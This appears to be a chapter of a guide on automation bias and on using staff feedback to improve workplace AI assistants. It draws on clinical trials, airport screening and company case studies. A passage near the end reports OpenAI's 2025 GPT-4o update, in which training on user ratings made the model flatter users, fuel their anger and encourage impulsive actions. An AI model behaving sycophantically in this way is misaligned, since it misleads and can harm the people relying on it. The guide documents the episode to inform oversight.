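Even a source can lead people to believe something false. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

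| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

When the AI was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 65% of cases with a supporting source, compared with 8% without one. They also followed its correct advice more often when it had a supporting source, but the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, staff who learn to "check the source" need to know that a real source can appear to support a wrong answer.

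### A traffic light for doctors

A cue at the moment of decision shows the user how much to doubt a particular answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same Lahore group had shown in an earlier trial that trained doctors still follow flawed advice. In the new trial, 72 doctors with AI training each worked through six written patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

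Half of the trial's design was the same for everyone, and the cue was what differed. Doctors in the control group saw the recommendation alone. Doctors in the other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and below that a percentage and a coloured light for the case in front of them. According to the trial's registry entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, three models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour:

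| Light | Average confidence of the three models | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests | Examine the recommendation critically |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | Rely on it more, with the standard warnings still on screen |

For example, if ChatGPT had scored 90% on the tests, an average confidence of 85% would have produced a red light, and an average confidence of 95% would have produced an orange one.

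Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which doctors had seen the cue. The points system was like the one in the Lahore trial of access to GPT-4o. The top diagnosis counted most, at up to 18 points (Syfrah, 2026, another copy of the registry entry). The group with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This is good evidence that the cue helped, since the researchers assigned it at random. It also shows that support at the moment of decision can further help people who have already been trained. But the true gain could be anything from barely noticeable to nearly double the reported figure. As in the earlier trial, the average covers all six cases, so the gain may have come from rejecting wrong advice, accepting right advice or both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. Doctors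 saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so an employer can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

### When the rating is wrong

A rating moves some of the user's trust from the assistant to the rating. This can do harm if the rating misses too many errors. Suppose staff catch half of an assistant's wrong answers without any cue. With a cue, they catch 80% of the errors that get a red light but only 20% of the rest, because they relax when the light isn't red. Out of 100 wrong answers, they would catch:

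| Errors with a red light | Caught among these | Caught among the rest | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 24 | 14 | 38 |

In this invented example, the light helps staff only if it turns red for more than half of the errors. If it turns red for less than half, they would do better without it.

Such a rating may work less well in ordinary use than it did in the Lahore trial. Language models learn from much of the same material, so they can all make the same mistake and rate a wrong answer highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also generated the advice. Errors that researchers insert into a recommendation may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes by itself. Before introducing a rating, an employer should test it on mistakes its own tool has made and count how many get a red light.

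Red lights on correct answers also cause trouble. If nine out of ten are false alarms, staff will probably start ignoring them or waste time redoing good work. In the uncertainty study that Raees and Papangelis list, showing people how unsure the AI was did not improve how they relied on it. The Lahore cue may have worked better because the doctors knew enough to make their own diagnosis once they had reason to doubt the advice.

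The accuracy figure can also mislead if it comes from tasks unlike the staff's own. A model that scores 90% on medical tests may do much worse on a hospital's hardest patients, and a tool's accuracy on general office tasks is a poor guide to its accuracy on custom quotes. A firm that has tested its tool on its own work should show staff that result instead.

### Adapting support to the user's trust

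People who trust an assistant too little and people who trust it too much need different help. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. When a participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the assistant gave reasons for its next answer. When the rating was above 8, the assistant gave reasons the answer might be wrong.

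Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. The model worked through every question ten times and gave its most common answer. To raise doubts, it showed the reasoning from one of the runs that had reached the other answer, if there was one. The results cover questions on which the person and the model first disagreed:

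| Trust before the question | Measure | No support | Adaptive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both kinds of error fell, which few other methods achieve. Timing seems to matter, because doctors who saw supporting reasons with every recommendation made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw any. In the experiments with supporting reasons, people had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait rather than from the reasons themselves. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause without any added reasons reduced over-reliance when trust was high. An "AI is thinking" message did not help people with low trust.

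The method would be hard to use in an office. The researchers tried to estimate people's trust from how the session went, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with reported trust (about 0.5) and often missed very low or high trust. The assistant would therefore have to ask staff after every task, which most would soon find annoying. Participants also had good grounds for adjusting their trust because they learned the right answer after each question, which staff rarely do. High trust may also be justified, in which case a list of doubts could lead someone to reject a correct answer. A fixed pause before expensive decisions is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to report their trust.

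### Planted errors and airport baggage

A planted error is a known mistake that someone inserts into AI output so that people can practise spotting errors or be tested on how well they do it. The best-known precedent comes from airports, which have used a system called threat image projection for more than two decades. While a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was not real, and if the screener lets the bag through, it displays a message that they missed one. The system records the result so the airport can see which threats each screener tends to miss.

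Projection addresses people's tendency to miss rare things. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. A salesperson checking quotes when one in 50 has a wrong price is closer to the second situation.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice blocks with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets in the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This supports regular refresher sessions. But they also found that rarity mainly changes how ready people are to report a target, not how well they can tell one from harmless clutter. Practice that makes people readier to report will therefore also produce more false alarms. An airport can accept that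 because a false alarm leads to a bag search and a miss could lead to deaths, but an accounts team has to weigh false alarms against misses more carefully.

These were laboratory tasks, so they don't show how much projection improves detection at a real checkpoint. Airport studies have often used projection to measure the effects of other training. In 2007, for example, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter reported that screeners found more projected threats at work after regular practice on a computer. These scores measure only how well screeners detect the projected pictures. Screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before, and a new kind of bomb may look like none of them.

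Planting errors in live office work is riskier than projecting a fake gun onto an airport screener's display, because a planted price could reach a customer in a quote. It is safer to plant errors in copies of old work, or to have the software block the document until it has revealed the mistake. A monthly refresher could take 20 minutes and use 15 old quotes, five of them containing mistakes the assistant has made, with feedback after each quote. Staff should know that the sessions exist and what the results are for, because people who feel tricked may put their effort into spotting the planted errors.

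### What 15 out of 50 means

Planted errors also answer a question that ordinary work can't, which is how many mistakes staff miss. Suppose the firm plants 50 errors over three months and staff catch 15. Their detection rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50) ≈ 17% to 43%

So the firm can be fairly sure that staff miss more than half of such errors, but it can't measure small improvements. If staff catch 22 of 50 in the next three months, the rate has risen to 44%, but a difference that large would happen by chance about one time in seven. Results for individuals are even less certain. If ten people judge five planted errors each, someone who catches three isn't clearly better than someone who catches one, so a manager shouldn't use these numbers in anyone's appraisal.

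The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. If staff found 12 real errors over the same period, and real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were around 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40 in total, of which 28 went out to customers. The uncertainty in the detection rate alone means the total could be anywhere from about 28 to 70. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the total would be higher still.

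The firm should count false alarms in the same sessions. Staff who reject every quote would catch all 50 planted errors.

### What the organisation rewards

Supporting checks can fail when the organisation's rules or workload work against them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army and Navy manage automated air defence. It describes the Army's approach to its Patriot missile system as biased towards the system, and the Navy's approach to its AEGIS combat system as biased towards the human. Crews in both services are highly trained, but they learn to treat the machine differently because the services have different doctrine, meaning the official rules for how a force operates.

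Relying on either automation or human judgment can end in disaster. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The Army had prepared them for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has almost no time to question each target. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending, so more human control would not have helped.

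Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations should review their policies whenever a system's capabilities change. They also describe what happens when nobody organises the training, as with drivers of partly automated cars, who often get new functions through a software update with written notes and no test. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls, and regulators began investigating that remedy four months later.

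Telling people they are responsible may not achieve much either. In a study of AI-assisted hiring that Romeo and Conti review, people checked recommendations more thoroughly after learning that the AI could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. An employer also has to leave time for the checks. If checking an invoice properly takes three minutes, a clerk with a target of 200 invoices a day would need ten hours for the checks alone.

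## How staff reports can improve the system

When a salesperson at the building-supplies firm spots a discount wrongly applied to a delivery charge, she usually corrects the quote and sends it. The customer gets the right price, but the assistant may make the same mistake for a colleague. A feedback channel lets staff report AI errors to people who can change the system, its settings or its permitted uses. Several companies have published measurements of systems that improved after staff feedback, though the gains were often small and other changes may explain some of them. None of the companies measured whether staff also got better at knowing when to trust the system.

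### From an error to a fix

Suppose Dan in sales asks for a quote for 40 sheets of plasterboard, and the assistant takes 10% off the $180 delivery charge. His report needs four facts:

- what he gave the assistant (the order, from a trade customer)
- what it produced (delivery at $162)
- what it should have produced (delivery at $180)
- what happened next (he corrected the quote before sending it).

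The software can add the date, the version of the assistant and the price list it used. The report goes to Marta, who maintains the price list and has time set aside for sorting reports. If it went to a shared mailbox, everyone who read it could assume somebody else would deal with it.

Marta runs the same order ten times, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The error appears seven times. It never appears when she changes the buyer to a retail customer. She then finds a line in the price list that says "Trade customers: 10% off all lines", which includes delivery. She changes the wording to "10% off all products, excluding delivery" and runs the order ten more times without an error.

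Ten clean runs are convincing here because the error used to appear so often. A rarer error would need more runs.

Marta also reruns the firm's saved quotes to check that the new wording hasn't caused other errors, and looks for past quotes that went out with the wrong delivery charge. She then tells Dan what she changed and updates the task briefing.

The cause is often harder to find. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that serves more than 30,000 employees of the chip company NVIDIA. It sends each question to one of seven components, which look up different kinds of information. When someone asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada had, the chatbot replied that it didn't have enough information. The answer was in the company's policies, but the chatbot had sent the question to the component for public holidays. A developer who saw only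 the question and the reply might have added another copy of the policy, which wouldn't have helped. The system therefore has to record its intermediate steps as well as its answers.

Software can help sort reports, but a person still has to check its conclusions. NVIDIA used a language model to look for questions that had gone to the wrong component. The model flagged 140, but only 32 had been misrouted. By those counts, 77% of its findings were false alarms, although the paper gives 77% as the model's accuracy.

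### What an employer can change in a vendor's tool

Marta fixed the delivery error without touching the model, which belongs to a vendor. An employer in her position can usually change several things:

- the standing instructions that go to the model with every request
- the documents and data the tool draws on
- settings, such as how serious a problem must be before the tool raises an alert
- permitted uses, for example by banning the tool for orders with more than one supplier
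- the checks and training material for staff.

If none of these works, the employer can send the vendor a reproducible example of the failure and stop using the tool for that task until the vendor fixes it.

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check clinicians' notes during a patient's visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one means advice is available, and a red alert interrupts the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda changed almost everything about the tool except the model, based on testing and clinicians' feedback.

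Early versions of the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details in a patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Clinicians' comments also helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests its clinics didn't offer. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda moved the check to when a clinician finishes a section of the notes.

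### Four channels and what they carry

| Channel | What it carries | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating inside the product | Whether the user liked an answer | The reason, and any error the user didn't notice |
| Logged override with a reason | The AI's output, the person's correction and why they made it | Wrong output that staff accepted |
| Incident report | What went wrong, how it happened and what harm it did | Errors that seemed trivial or that someone caught in time |
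| Review meeting | Problems that several people share, including slow or awkward steps | Exact inputs, outputs and numbers |

Rating an answer takes one click, but few people do it. NVIDIA collected 1,224 ratings in three months, 495 of them negative. At about 2,000 questions a week, that is roughly one rating for every 20 answers. Most people who clicked thumbs-down didn't explain why, and company policy restricted storing complete questions and answers, which made the causes harder to find.

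A negative rating doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a tool that comments on programmers' code. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who disliked a comment about an unexplained number in the code, although the comment followed the usual coding standards. In a survey of 137 users, 12.4% complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 10.9% about incorrect ones. A thumbs-down doesn't distinguish between these complaints, which need different fixes.

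Overrides with reasons are much more informative but take longer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support workers saw two AI-written replies to each message. They recorded which reply was better, whether they would use it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing. Each of these four steps typically took one to two minutes, which adds up to roughly an hour a day at about 11 cases a day, though Airbnb says these workers remained about as productive as their colleagues.

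Airbnb also tested when to ask for this information, using about 2,000 cases. Reviewers agreed with workers' notes on missing information 76.5% of the time when workers wrote them during the case and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. Timing made little difference to the other three steps. An employer short of time could therefore ask staff to note missing information during the case and leave the rest until afterwards.

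Incident reports suit errors with consequences, such as a wrong price that reached a customer, because somebody needs to know how the error got past every check. Meetings and visits can reveal problems that nobody thinks of as errors. When Penda's team watched clinicians at work in every clinic, they found AI Consult was often too slow to be useful, which earlier testing had not shown. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

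### Three reports from forty errors

Suppose the quoting assistant writes 1,000 drafts and gets 40 wrong. Staff notice 30% of the errors and report a quarter of those they notice:

reports = 1,000 × 4% × 30% × 25% = 3

Anyone who treats reports as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the error rate is 0.3%, when it is really 4%.

Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the firm receives 30 reports from 10,000 drafts in one quarter and 15 from 10,000 in the next. The assistant may have improved, staff may have become worse at noticing errors, or they may have stopped bothering to report them. An audit can tell these apart. An auditor picks 1,000 drafts at random, works out the correct price for each, and compares it with both the draft and the quote that staff sent. On average, the audit would find:

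| | Reports from 10,000 drafts | Errors among 1,000 audited drafts | Errors that staff had corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| Second quarter, if the assistant makes half as many errors | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| Second quarter, if staff notice half as many | 15 | 40 | 6 |
| Second quarter, if staff report half as many of those they notice | 15 | 40 | 12 |

The sample has to be random because staff choose which errors to report, and they are likely to choose the obvious ones. It also has to be fairly large, because with a true error rate of 4%, even an audit of 1,000 drafts would usually find anywhere between 28 and 52 errors. The number of corrected errors is even less certain, so planted errors are a better way to measure detection.

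This audit takes 50 hours at three minutes a draft. A small firm could spread it over a year, but it would then learn about a change much later. ByteDance has people check a sample of its tool's comments every day, usually no more than 10%, and treats user ratings only as a supplement.

A rise in reports can be good news. If Marta introduces a one-click form and reports double, the most likely explanation is that reporting has become easier.

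### What makes people report

Aviation has the best-known reporting system. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

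The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA issues safety alerts and a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so people can see that somebody reads them.

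In recent years the system has received roughly 100,000 reports a year. That figure doesn't show how much the protection for reporters encourages reporting, because pilots also have a strong personal interest in safe flying. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is.

Hospitals have had more trouble getting staff to report harm. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department looked at cases of harm that doctors had found in a sample of Medicare patients' records. Hospital staff had reported only about 14% of them. In most of the other cases, staff hadn't thought they were supposed to report the event. An office can expect the same problem if it asks staff to report "AI incidents" without giving examples.

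Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in Australia in 2006 about what stopped them from reporting. The most common answer, from about 60% of each group, was that they got no feedback. Many doctors also said the form took too long. These are the reasons people gave, so they don't prove that shorter forms or faster replies would produce more reports.

Still, an employer can copy these ideas cheaply. A button beside each output could create a report with the input, output and version attached, so that the employee only has to write one sentence. Marta could reply within a week, even if only to say that she couldn't reproduce the error. Protection matters most for an employee who has already sent a customer the wrong price, because reporting the assistant's mistake means admitting her own. If managers use such reports in her appraisal, she will probably stop making them.

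### Feedback that makes a system worse

An AI system can learn to repeat errors that staff have accepted. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes this feedback loop in cases where clinicians accept wrong recommendations. The same could happen with the invoice assistant that gave 30 of 60 credit notes the wrong budget code. If clerks correct 18 of those, the other 12 enter the records looking like confirmed answers. If the vendor later trains the assistant on those records, one in five of its credit note examples will be wrong.

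Testing the new version on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answer key would contain the same mistakes. The firm needs a separate set of invoices that someone has coded without seeing the assistant's answers.

Training on what people like can also do harm. When Airbnb trained its system on the replies that workers had clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb used only preferred replies that workers had also adopted, the citation score was 0.137 and the helpfulness score was 0.718, both above where they started. Workers were probably more careful when choosing a reply to send to a customer than when comparing two drafts.

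The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users in late April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It did not publish a test of how much the ratings contributed.

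The checks before release also relied heavily on what users liked. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the release on 25 April, recognised the problem by the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. OpenAI later said that the release was the wrong decision and that concerns of this kind could block a future launch, even if the measurements looked good.

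OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised more ways for users to test models and comment on them before release. An office that collects ratings should compare them with checked answers, because a manager's thumbs-up for an assistant that praised her budget doesn't show whether the figures add up.

Corrections can also change as they are added to the system. GA technologies, a Japanese company, uses a language model to turn programmers' comments on each other's code into rules for an AI reviewer. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these rules with the original comments. Of 56 passages that the AI reviewer later gave as reasons for its comments, only 2 were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added to something a programmer had said, and 16 had no source the researchers could find.

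The additions weren't necessarily bad. In a small test on ten pieces of code with a known problem, the AI reviewer found the problem in all ten when given the rules, in eight when given the original comments, and in three when given neither. But if Marta asks a chatbot to turn Dan's report into an instruction, she should show him the result before using it, since he knows what he meant.

### Systems that changed after staff feedback

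At least four companies have used staff feedback to change deployed systems and have published measurements of those systems. They measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank the companies.

| Organisation | What it changed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Retrained the models that find documents and write replies | Correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2% |
| NVIDIA | Retrained the component that rewrites questions | Correct rewrites rose from 73.8% to 77.5% |
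| ByteDance | Removed types of comment that programmers ignored | Comments followed by a change to the code rose from about 20% to 26.7% |
| Penda Health | Adjusted alerts, instructions and speed | Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it |

The strongest evidence that detailed staff feedback can improve a system comes from Airbnb, where training on feedback from live cases cut the share of incorrect replies from 14.9% to 11.8%. A system trained on similar judgements that the company had previously collected outside daily work got 13.2% of replies wrong, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on collecting feedback during live cases. The live method also shortened the time between updates from months to weeks. But the test cases came from the same trial as the live feedback, which probably favoured the system trained on it.

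NVIDIA's result is much weaker. Its team reviewed 250 of the 495 complaints, found ten in which the chatbot had rewritten the question wrongly, and based 5,000 artificial examples on four of them. It used most of these examples for training and some for testing, so the improvement may not carry over to real questions from employees. The team also retrained the component that chooses where to send each question. Accuracy stayed at 96%, though the new model was about a tenth of the size and much faster.

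Fixing both faults completely would have resolved fewer than one in ten complaints, because NVIDIA classed the other 91.5% as "other errors". Shukla and colleagues show that the chatbot now answers the question about Canadian vacation days, but they don't report whether employees' complaints fell.

At ByteDance, the accuracy of the tool's comments also rose from about 25% to a peak of 75% over 18 weeks, but the company redesigned the whole system during that time. The effect of feedback is easier to see in the last few weeks. The company tracked how often programmers changed the lines that each type of comment referred to, and from week 14 it removed the types with low rates. This raises the average even if the remaining comments don't improve. Programmers still benefit from fewer useless comments, but some of the removed ones may have been correct warnings worth following. Programmers also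 change code for other reasons, so not every change was a response to the tool.

Penda's comparison is the most relevant to real outcomes because it covers 39,849 patient visits and the clinics chose at random which clinicians got the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records didn't know which clinicians had used it. But the study compares the adjusted tool with no tool, so it can't show what clinicians' feedback added. The tool's effect grew after the first month, when Penda had made its last adjustments, but Penda also started coaching clinicians to use it then. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

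Many changes based on feedback may do nothing. At GA technologies, 464 rules could have been used during the 65-day study. The AI reviewer cited 259 of them, and only 94 led to a comment with a recorded change to the code. A citation doesn't mean a rule was useful, because the reviewer sometimes cited one just to say that no change was needed. Asada and colleagues didn't measure code quality before and after, so their study can't show whether the rules improved it.

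### Whether reporting improves staff judgement

A feedback channel could help calibrate trust if staff learn from the replies. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted to an assistant's record only when they found out which answers were right. Dan gets that information from Marta's reply. A monthly bulletin could pass it on to colleagues who never saw the error, and could also report the proportion of audited drafts that were right.

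None of the four companies tested this. Airbnb's workers used AI replies 4.5% more often after the update, which could be because the replies had improved or because workers had started to trust them too much. Zhao and colleagues list trust calibration as a subject for future research.

Penda came closer, because it tracked how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved. It told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and with coaching they resolved more alerts. Penda had reason to encourage this, because it had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. But clinicians can improve their score by following every alert, including wrong ones, so the score doesn't measure whether they can recognise a bad alert.

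The share of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had improved their own practice. The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or at writing notes that avoid red alerts, but neither would show that they knew when the tool was wrong.

An employer could test whether feedback helps staff spot errors by sending replies and monthly bulletins to a randomly chosen half of its teams, while the other half continue to report errors without hearing back. After three months, everyone would judge the same set of old quotes, some containing errors the assistant had made. If the feedback helps, the first group should accept fewer wrong quotes than the second without rejecting more correct ones.
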